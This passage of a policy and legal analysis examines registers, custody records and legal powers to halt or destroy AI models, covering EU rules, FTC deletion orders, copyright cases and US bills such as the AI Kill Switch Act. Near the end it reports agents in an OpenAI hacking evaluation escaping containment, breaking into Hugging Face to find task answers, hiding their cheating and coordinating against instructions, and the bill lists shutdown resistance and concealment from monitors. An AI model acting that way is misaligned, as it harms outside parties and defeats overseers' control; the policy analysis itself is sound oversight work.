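### When a modified model counts as new

The EU has the most definite rule on modified models. The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, treat a company that changes someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indicator of such a change. Its *General FAQ* confirms the one-third figure and adds that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

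In the example, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, equivalent to training the model on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company without the original figure would therefore have to notify the Commission after a much smaller modification. A company that exceeds the applicable limit must notify the Commission as the provider of a model with systemic risk.

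The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet the rule's threshold. That is tolerable when the rule only decides who should write technical documentation, but it is a serious gap in a register meant to support destruction orders. Someone who removed the example model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would use 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, one fifty-thousandth of what the rule requires. Nobody would have to register the resulting model, even though it might be the most dangerous version in existence.

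A regulator could instead compare how the two models behave. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, describe two direct ways to do this. Testers can profile each model's capabilities, or compare the two models' answers question by question. The second method is useful because models with the same total score can fail on different questions. Regulators could also use easier, indirect measures, such as the amount of data or computing used in the modification, once experiments had shown how well these predict a change in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no cut-off and say that no objective one exists.

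Behavioural tests would catch the model without safeguards but would miss a compressed copy that still behaved like the original. That copy would not count as new, so its holder would file nothing, even though a destruction order has to cover it.

Whether a modified model counts as "new" determines both whether it needs a fresh safety assessment and whether an order against the original extends to it. A test of behaviour or compute is reasonable for the first question, but the second depends on whether the model was derived from the original. The register should therefore record the parent of every version, however small the change. Ball's definition of a developer would help because it includes anyone who fine-tunes a model, with no minimum amount of compute. His spending threshold would still exempt nearly all of these people from the disclosure duties.

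### When to file

Filing before training gives the authority the most time. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main run, so the EU's two-week notification period can begin before training does. Erben and colleagues suggest an initial filing three to four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. The first would include the number and type of chips and the expected length of the run.

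The Center for AI Policy's bill would also require disclosure of where a model is trained and the name of any cloud company involved. These details would help officials trace copies, because the first copies are the checkpoints at the training site. An official who learns about the model only at release would have to reconstruct months of backup history.

McKernon and colleagues prefer filing before public release. By then the developer knows the model's real size and test results, and it does not have to register the many experiments it abandons. They accept that someone could steal a model or lose control of it during development, and think governments should eventually get information earlier. Filing before release also needs a waiting period to give any protection. If a developer files on Monday and publishes the weights on Tuesday, the authority has only one day to stop a release that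 it cannot reverse.

A rule that depends on release also has to deal with models that stay inside a company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the EU's AI Act can still apply to a model kept in-house. The Commission treats a model as on the market if the company's internal use of it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A model used only to help with research might meet neither condition.

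The third possible moment for filing is when somebody acquires a copy. If a developer supplies weights to twenty banks under contract, each bank could file on receipt, and the authority could compare its filing with the developer's. A mismatch would show that someone had made a mistake or was hiding something. The register would also need a single filing date for models that already existed when it opened. The Center for AI Policy's bill exempts existing systems, which would leave copies already in circulation unrecorded.

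A register would best support a destruction order if it required a short filing before training, a full filing some weeks before release, and a notice of each later transfer of the model.

### A custody record

The notices of transfer would be part of a custody record, a running account of where a model's weights are and who can access them. Ball's draft would require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among many other things, "chain-of-custody for artifacts", but it does not specify what the record should contain. A record that officials could use to carry out a destruction order would need at least the following.

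| Entry | Use to an official | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each weight file, with the version's parent | Confirms that a file on a server is the registered one | Misses altered copies, because any change to a file changes its hash |
| Storage sites and cloud accounts, including backups | Gives a list of places to secure and erase | Leaves out copies that the holder has forgotten or hidden |
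| People and programs with access | Shows whose access to cut and whom to question | Does not reveal what someone copied before leaving |
| Transfers, with date, version and recipient | Leads from the developer to other holders | Covers only transfers that the parties admit to |
| Deletions, with date and method | Saves a search for copies that no longer exist | Rests on the holder's word unless somebody checked |

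Governments already keep comparable records for dangerous materials. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers pathogens and toxins, requires disclosures and inspections and runs background checks on key people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material, which records their design and the conditions under which people may possess and distribute them. It also regularly inspects the manufacturers.

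Nuclear inspectors check whether a facility's opening stock, plus what arrived and minus what left, equals the amount they measure. A shortfall may mean theft. This check doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

Pathogens are a closer match. A laboratory can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so counting vials is a poor way to tell how much exists, and the authorities have to concentrate on people, premises and transfers. Model weights are even easier to multiply, because copying a file doesn't take the skill and equipment that growing a pathogen does. An inspector of weights would therefore learn more from the access logs than from the storage room, because the logs show whether someone read the whole file and sent it elsewhere.

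The record would thus be much better for locating a cooperative holder's copies than for revealing theft. It would still be quite useful. With a hosted model, the developer and its partners may hold every copy, and officials with a complete list could check each one instead of having to search for them. The record would also make concealment riskier, since finding an undeclared copy would prove that the developer had filed a false record.

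### Thieves, small developers and open weights

The same list would be very useful to a thief. A foreign intelligence service that obtained it would know which data centre to attack and which employees to bribe. McKernon and colleagues name leaks among the main risks of any register, although they mean leaks of trade secrets and training methods.

The designer can reduce this danger by dividing the information. The central register would hold the developer's name, the versions, their parents and a contact who must answer at any hour. The developer would keep the custody record and produce it to inspectors or on receipt of an order. Every month, the developer could file a hash of the whole record, adding a random number first so that nobody could guess the contents and test the guess. The hash would reveal nothing about the sites, but if the authority later demanded the record, it could compute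 the hash again and detect any change.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. The hash cannot reveal a copy that the developer never included in the record, so the authority would also need inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A developer resisting a destruction order could also refuse to produce the record. Requiring developers to give the authority an encrypted copy of the record, which two officials would have to unlock together, would guard against refusal but give thieves another target. That risk seems worth taking for the few companies with the most capable models.

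Those companies probably keep much of this information already for their own security. Keeping it could be a lot of work for a small developer, which is another reason to set the trigger carefully. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models, and another 126 possible ones, at the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which marks general-purpose models. Requiring detailed custody records for more than 300 models would burden many firms whose models nobody is likely to want destroyed, and officials would have little time to check each record.

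Open-weight developers can record hashes, storage sites and access until release, but afterwards they cannot know who holds a copy. The EU exempts many open-source models from technical documentation requirements, though not those with systemic risk. For a destruction register, officials could reasonably ask an open-weight developer for a custody record up to publication, along with the hashes, the publication date and the sites where it posted the files. After publication, the entry should state that unknown people hold copies, so that officials don't mistake the developer's list for a complete one.

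The alternative is to require everyone who downloads the weights to register. Students, hospitals and small firms would have to file, and the authority would have to process their forms. A person who wanted the model for a crime would not register, and someone who held a copy unlawfully might refuse, arguing that filing would amount to a confession.

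## Destroying models trained on unlawfully obtained data or works

Authorities have usually ordered companies to destroy models because the companies trained them on data they had no right to use. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counted at least nine more FTC settlements that required this after the Cambridge Analytica order of 2019. In these cases the FTC accused a company of breaking a promise or a law, then asked which models had resulted from the violation.

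### Five FTC orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, collected data about Facebook users through an app after telling them it would not download their names or anything else that identified them. The FTC found that claim false. In its *Final Order* of November 2019, the FTC told the company to delete the data, along with every algorithm, equation or other work that "originated, in whole or in part" from it. The company had to do this within ten days of the order's effective date, which was sixty days after it received the order. Within the same ten days, it had to name under oath everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it. A second sworn statement, confirming the deletion, was due within thirty days.

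The list of recipients resembles part of a custody record, but the company had to compile it after the violation, from memory or surviving files. By 2019 the company had collapsed, and it did not contest the case. The FTC also ordered two individuals, the app's developer Aleksandr Kogan and the former chief executive Alexander Nix, to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. Without those orders, either man might have kept a copy after the company collapsed.

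Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it promised to apply face recognition only if users turned the feature on, then activated it automatically for nearly everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, set separate deadlines for different material:

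- 30 days for the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts
- 90 days for face embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of a face, unless the person had expressly consented by then
- 90 days for "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users

The definition of the models makes no exception for users who consented afterwards. Later consent could therefore prevent the destruction of a person's embedding, but not of a model trained on that person's photos.

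Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If another law or a pending lawsuit required it to keep any material, it had to describe the material, name the legal duty, and confirm deletion within 30 days after the duty ended. The FTC could demand further sworn reports on ten days' notice and interview willing staff. The agency also agreed to publish the company's compliance report, with trade secrets removed, after a request described in the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. But the order did not require an outside expert to examine Everalbum's computers.

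In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo faced a case over a weight-management service they marketed to children as young as eight. They had collected children's personal and health information without the parental consent that federal law requires, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the order used the same wording as Everalbum's for models developed with the children's information, and again allowed 90 days to comply and required a sworn statement. The companies also paid $1.5 million. The FTC reports that a federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022.

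Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had let staff view customers' private recordings. The FTC sought the deletion of data, models and algorithms derived from videos that Ring had unlawfully reviewed. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring* reports that Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete recordings that employees or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research, along with any models developed from that work. The requirement did not cover every model trained on customer video. The FTC (2023) obtained the order in June, and in it Ring neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to appeal.

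Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in its stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The allegations against it were mainly about how it used the system. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* lists failures to test accuracy, enforce image quality, train employees and consider whether the system would disproportionately harm people because of race or gender. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned such systems from Rite Aid's stores for five years. It also gave the company 45 days to delete the images and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and to swear that it had done so.

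Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify every recipient of the images or derived models, apart from government bodies, send each one the complaint and order, tell it to delete the material, and demand written confirmation. The FTC received copies of the instructions and any replies, so it would know who the recipients were. The order did not directly bind a recipient that had not acted in concert with Rite Aid, so an independent company could refuse to delete the material.

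Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time. A bankruptcy filing normally freezes legal action against a company, but according to the order, the FTC's case fell under an exception for enforcing regulatory powers. This matters for a destruction regime because a failed developer's models may be the assets its creditors most want to sell.

The differences in wording affect whether an order covers derivative models. The Cambridge Analytica order covered any work product that *originated* even partly from the data, so it would probably cover a model distilled from one of the company's algorithms. The Everalbum order covered models developed *using* biometric information. A new model trained only on the outputs of an Everalbum model might not meet that description, even though its abilities would derive indirectly from the same information. An order meant to cover distilled models should name them explicitly.

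### Relief has to fit the violation

The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices but does not mention deleting models. The FTC's authority to demand deletion comes from its general power to stop violations through its own orders or a court injunction. Since *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* in 1946, courts have left the choice of remedy to the FTC unless the remedy has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practice.

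A company that collects photos deceptively to train a model wants the model. If it deletes the photos but keeps the model, it has complied with an order about privacy and still has what it broke the law to get. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum settlement because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, quoted that statement in 2022. Chopra complained that commissioners had earlier let violators keep algorithms that drew much of their value from ill-gotten data.

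Chopra's word "forfeit" creates a legal difficulty. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use section 13(b) of the FTC Act, its main injunction power, to recover money from wrongdoers. A defendant could argue that taking away a valuable model amounts to the same thing. The FTC could reply with an argument from Daniel Wilf-Townsend's article *The Deletion Remedy*. According to Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in Jotwell, the article argues that deletion isn't really disgorgement, the legal term for giving up past profits, because it involves no payment and controls what the company does from now on, which an injunction can do.

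Gesser and colleagues add that the FTC may impose "fencing-in" relief, restrictions that go beyond the original violation to make a repeat less likely. This could justify ordering a company to delete a model even if it has since obtained proper consent for new data. Such relief is harder to use against a company that made one mistake and has no plans to collect such data again.

No court decided a contested argument over deletion in any of the five orders. Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the FTC's motion, and the other companies settled. Gesser and colleagues note that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that it might not get from a court. The orders are good evidence of what companies will accept to end a case, but weaker evidence of what a judge would impose on a frontier developer that contested deletion.

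### The FTC's retreat

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to modify or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the result for Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews. An earlier settlement had barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service. In December 2025 the FTC set that settlement aside because the complaint did not allege that Rytr had itself deceived anyone or knew that its users would. The FTC concluded that an order with no actual violation behind it burdened innovation and did not benefit the public.

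Rytr's order did not require the company to delete a model. The FTC's reasoning makes a deletion order harder to justify when the only complaint is that people might misuse a model, but it doesn't rule out deletion where a company obtained data by deception. Cancelling the older deletion orders would have little practical effect, since the companies should have erased the models years ago.

The FTC's change in attitude goes further than the Rytr decision required. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference on 30 March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford also point to a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney that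 required no deletion.

On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, contrary to its privacy policy and without restricting their use. The settlement permanently bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but it does not require anyone to delete data or a model. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the settlement also omits the continuing compliance programme found in many earlier privacy orders.

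The outside company was Clarifai, which had used the photos to train face-recognition models in 2014. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told the office of Representative Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

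The models seem to have been deleted, but no order required it, and the only public evidence is a company's assurance to a congressional office. If the FTC had copied the Rite Aid order, OkCupid would have had to tell Clarifai to delete the models and pass Clarifai's reply to the FTC. This would have required little of the FTC, but it would not have recovered what Clarifai gained from the models over as many as twelve years.

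### Data protection in South Korea and Europe

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model it had built for Apple to score how likely a customer was to have enough money for a payment. Alipay had built the model using data on about 40 million users, which the payment company Kakao Pay had sent without their consent. The data included people who did not use Apple's services. The commission also fined Kakao Pay and Apple.

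Deleting Alipay's model is much easier to justify than deleting a large language model would be. Alipay's model had one purpose, and the unlawfully transferred data let it score Kakao Pay's customers. Destroying the model ended a use of their data that those customers had never agreed to, and probably few other people depended on it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that an authority may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate to the facts of the case.

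The Board first asks whether a model still contains personal data. It treats a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract people's data from the weights or obtain it through ordinary questions. If a model fails that test, keeping it counts as processing personal data, and the unlawful training may make its later use unlawful too. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, EU data-protection law no longer applies to its operation. The Board expects a company that buys somebody else's model to check how the developer trained it.

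The FTC's orders depended mainly on where a model came from, so a single unlawfully obtained photo could be enough to require a model's destruction, even if nobody could ever recover the photo. Under the European approach, what remains in the weights also matters. This approach suits a remedy meant to protect the people in the data, but it could let a company keep an anonymous model trained on valuable data it obtained illegally.

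### Copyright and the status of weights

American copyright law explicitly allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles "by means of which" someone could reproduce them (17 U.S.C. § 503). Courts can also impound these items while a case is pending. The law dates from a time of printing plates and film negatives, so its use against a model depends on two disputed points.

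An author who wants a model destroyed must first prove infringement. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held, on the evidence before them, that training language models on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In one of those cases, against Anthropic, the judge treated the company's downloading of pirated books as a separate matter. Anthropic later agreed to a settlement that required it to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but not to destroy any model.

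If an author proves that the training infringed copyright, the court must also decide whether the weights are a copy of the work or an article for making copies. US law defines a copy broadly, as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work with the help of a machine. A drive holding weights that reliably generate a whole chapter of a novel fits that definition reasonably well. If a model learned something about English from the novel but cannot reproduce any of it, the argument that its weights are a copy is much weaker.

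In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs used in training. A week later, in a case brought by the German music-rights society GEMA over nine songs, the Regional Court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics, because simple prompts made them produce recognisable lyrics.

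The rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because the Munich court had evidence of memorised text, while the London court found that the model before it held no copies. On that view, a rights holder who wants a model destroyed should test whether it reproduces the work, since proof that the work was in the training data may not be enough. Even then, destruction under § 503 is discretionary, and a judge could prefer damages or a filter, particularly if the protected text was a tiny part of what the model had learned.

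### When a small part of the data is tainted

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's practice a "no bad bytes" rule. The FTC's orders apply to models developed "in whole or in part" from unlawful data, however small that part is. He thinks the rule is especially hard to defend for leading language models, because the unlawful data may contribute so little of their value.

The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier shows the scale of the problem. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens and needed about 20 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer unlawfully included 100,000 books of 130,000 tokens each:

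100,000 × 130,000 = 13 billion tokens

13 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.09 per cent

At an assumed price of $2 a chip-hour, the training run cost $40 million, of which the books' proportional share is about $35,000. An order to delete the model would destroy more than a thousand times that share. The developer could spend another $40 million to train a replacement without the books, and the new model would probably be very similar.

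A share of tokens can be misleading, though, because a few thousand medical records might supply most of a model's ability to recognise a rare disease. Wilf-Townsend's test therefore measures how much of the model's *value* came from the unlawful data. A developer could estimate this by training smaller models with and without the data and comparing their performance, although the results might not hold at full size. If that share of value is low, he would still allow deletion after considering the company's culpability, the hardship to each side, and alternatives such as filters or machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data.

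Kaminski objects that Wilf-Townsend's test would bring back disputes over valuation. Privacy harms are hard to price, and deletion appealed to regulators partly because they did not have to put a dollar figure on anyone's injury. Under the test, a developer could hire experts to argue for years about what each dataset contributed.

Lee distinguishes *data-based* deletion, which responds to how a company made a model, from *use-based* deletion, which responds to harm the model causes in operation. She criticizes deletion because it can harm businesses that did nothing wrong while barely affecting the wrongdoer. One company may collect data, another train a model on it, a third fine-tune the model and a fourth sell a product that relies on it.

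OkCupid broke its promise to users, but Clarifai had the models, so deleting them did not directly penalize OkCupid. The Rite Aid order covered models derived from the stores' images, but Lee points out that those models might not include the system Rite Aid had used unfairly. The five-year ban protected shoppers from false accusations more than the deletion clause did.

The critique is weaker where the company that broke the law also built and kept the model, as Everalbum did. Deletion also helps people whose private information a model can reveal, because every further answer might expose it again, but it doesn't remove copies that others already have. A regulator should have a strong reason to order the deletion of a general-purpose model that hospitals, schools and software firms use every day, rather than impose a fine or order retraining within a set time.

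### The argument from deterrence

Supporters of deletion answer that fines are too small to change what large companies do. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former FTC adviser, argued this in CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, saying that "the data and the models are where the money is". Ring's $5.8 million payment was negligible for Amazon, its owner. The FTC also can't fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act's general ban on deception, although it can under some other laws, including the children's privacy statute used against WW. After *AMG* took away one way for the FTC to recover money, deletion was one of the few remedies it had left that were costly for companies. Kaminski suspects that the commissioners who promoted deletion meant it as a replacement.

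The threat of destroying a model is effective partly because the penalty is disproportionate, which is what critics object to. A rule that took away only the value added by the unlawful data would often be too weak to deter anyone. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by using such data, with a one-in-five chance of discovery. If discovery only meant giving up the gain, the expected loss would be $1 million, and breaking the law would still be profitable. If it meant losing a $40 million model, the expected loss would be $8 million, and a careful company would pay for lawful data.

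That argument works for a company that knows it is taking a risk. It is much less persuasive for a company whose data supplier gave it convincing but false assurances, and it doesn't justify the losses of customers who could not have known about the violation. Deletion also lets the company keep whatever it earned from the model before the order. If a developer expects a model to be obsolete in two years, the prospect of a deletion order after a five-year investigation will do little to deter it.

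Ben Winters, then of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, described a more modest benefit in CyberScoop's article. The threat of deletion encourages companies to record which data went into which model, because a company that cannot show this risks having to delete more models. These records would also help officials later trace a model's derivatives. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals cautioned that compliance is complicated in practice, because developers don't build AI systems to return to an earlier state.

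A statute could use that incentive without adopting the "no bad bytes" rule. It could make deletion the default when a developer knowingly used unlawful data, but let the developer keep the model if it proved, at its own expense, that the data had added little or that it had removed the data's influence. Doubt about the data's value would count against the developer, which has the records, and this answers much of Kaminski's objection. The developer should not run the model while it gathers the proof, because it could otherwise profit from delay. If the developer acted in good faith, the authority could first set a deadline for retraining.

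Use-based deletion needs different rules, because a model trained on lawful data can still hurt people. Lee compares it to a product recall, where the regulator needs evidence of a hazardous defect but need not prove that the maker did anything wrong. Recalls normally escalate from warning labels and minor repairs to a halt in production and refunds. Lee thinks destroying a model on this ground could be justified if the offence were egregious or the potential harm great, but that in many cases it would not be.

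## Powers to halt, seize or destroy dangerous models

A model trained entirely on lawful data can still help someone make a weapon, or act against its developer's instructions. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission take such a model off the market. The United States has no law written for this purpose, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Members of Congress and an advocacy group have drafted several such laws, whose powers range from blocking a model's release to supervising its destruction.

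| Text | Trigger | Who decides | What the authority may order | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill, 2024 (lapsed) | A review finds too little protection against weapons and cyber risks | Under Secretary of Commerce | No deployment | 10 years in prison; $1 million a day |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
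| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 (House bill) | A listed incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Suspension or shutdown, with the weights preserved | $20 million a day |
| Center for AI Policy draft, 2024 | The holder has no permit, or the President declares an emergency | New agency; President | Refusal of permission to hold weights; seizure | 25 years in prison |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 (bill) | The model is superintelligent or shows a warning trait | New federal department | Destruction, or removal of a capability | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

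### Blocking a release or a sale

The mildest American proposal is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to test whether it could help with biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. A new office in the Commerce Department would design the test and review the results. The Under Secretary in charge could prohibit deployment after finding that the developer had not done enough to reduce these risks, but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The first review, second review and appeal could each take up to 90 days, so the process could last nine months.

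Almost any capable model can explain some chemistry that would be useful to a poisoner, so an official needs to know how much the model adds. Under the Romney bill, the office would compare what a person could do with the model to what they could do without a covered frontier model. That person would still have textbooks, search engines and smaller models, so the baseline would rise as the smaller models improved.

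The Under Secretary could act only when someone was seeking to deploy a model, so the office could do nothing if researchers found a dangerous ability six months after release. The definition also requires a covered model to be "accessible to users in the United States", and a developer could argue that an unreleased model is not accessible to anyone.

The EU can still act once a model is on the market. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and, if they are not enough, test the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by alerting the office. The Commission may then open a dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers safety measures, the Commission may make them binding. It may also "request" that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and may fine a provider that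 ignores the request.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets an oddly low bar for its most severe measures, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A withdrawal or recall would cost the provider far more, but the request only has to be "necessary and appropriate". General EU law still requires proportionality, and the provider can go to the EU's courts, so a recall without a good evaluation behind it would probably fail in court.

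The Act defines recall for AI systems as returning the product, taking it out of service or disabling it. It does not define recall for models, which leaves the Commission some room to decide what customers must do with their copies. Article 93 does not mention erasing the provider's own weights, and a provider that withdrew a model from Europe could keep selling it elsewhere.

The Commission appears not to have used this power in the four months since it took effect. It is unlikely to start with older models, because providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

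### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to prepare for an order. Each covered company would need the technical means to shut a model down or to cut off its users, including a single account or pattern of use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days from enactment to write the rules. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) points out that no law now requires companies to have these means. It cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement.

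The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
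- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Examples of loss of control include a model that changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. The fourth, read literally, would cover a customer-service model that kept trying to sell insurance after its operator told it to stop. The order must be proportionate to the incident, so this case might justify restricting one account but not closing a service with millions of users.

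The list is also too narrow in one respect, because it does not include dangerous abilities. If officials learned that a model could design a new pathogen, they could not issue an order until one of the four incidents had happened. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for empowering the government when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the U.S. House of Representatives text mentions credible risk only when describing the controls that companies might have to build.

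The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding. A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then have to verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic method. The Secretary would report the incident and the order to Congress.

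The company would have very little time to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary issued an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the timetable would be:

- **Noon on Wednesday 3 March:** the company's 48 hours to ask for reconsideration end.
- **Five days after the request, so Monday 8 March at the latest:** the Secretary must decide, and silence counts as a refusal.
- **Friday 30 April:** the 60 days for asking the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order end.

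A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for orders, so an order could shut down a company's main product for months. This may violate the constitutional right to due process.

Breaking the bill's general rules could bring a fine of up to $2 million a day. The maximum would rise to $20 million a day for disobeying an order or failing in the duties that follow from one, including preserving the weights. At that rate, 25 days of fines would equal the $500 million that the smallest covered company earns from the model in a year. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing either fine. A company that corrected a trivial violation or technical defect within 30 days of discovering it would not be in breach.

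### Testing the bill on two cases

Suppose a developer runs no service itself but publishes the weights of a model that cost $150 million in computing. A download page might count as a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service, but the developer would not operate the model or earn $500 million a year from it, both of which the bill requires, so the Secretary could not order the developer to do anything.

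A cloud company that runs the model for paying customers could be covered, but only if it earned $500 million from the model. Twenty companies could each earn $100 million a year from it, $2 billion in total, without any of them being covered.

CISA could close part of this gap by setting a lower revenue threshold for hosts, since it would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available. Lowering the threshold would be more useful than adding publishers of weights to the definitions, because only a host could carry out a shutdown order.

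Representative Lieu cited the second case when he introduced the bill. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal evaluation that measured models' hacking ability by prompting them to attempt advanced attacks.

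Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face to find answers for their assigned task. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office arguing for a much stricter law, adds that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

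The bill lists both concealment and pursuit of an unintended goal. But an occurrence counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they escaped.

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods in a "controlled environment". The government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's computers. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not require to take place in a controlled environment. The government's best answer would be that the break-in occurred outside the test, even though the test led to it. OpenAI's reading fits the bill's wording slightly better, although it would exclude the incident that the sponsor used to justify the bill.

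The drafters may not have had the incident in mind. The draft is dated Monday 13 July, and Hugging Face seems to have made its announcement that same week. One extra sentence would solve the problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a model affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test.

It would matter less that one of the models was unreleased. OpenAI would probably qualify as a covered company through its commercial models, and whether a model is covered depends only on the cost of its computing. A laboratory with no commercial product would not be covered, even if its agents did the same thing.

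The bill's reporting requirement would also have been too slow, because it would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to notice the attack, the Secretary might not have heard about it until a month after it began.

### A permit to hold weights

The Center for AI Policy proposes that the government decide, before anything goes wrong, who may possess a dangerous model. It published a draft bill in April 2024. Its *Model Legislation* (2025), a later version, bases permits on independent private audits and still includes emergency powers. The group offered both drafts to congressional offices.

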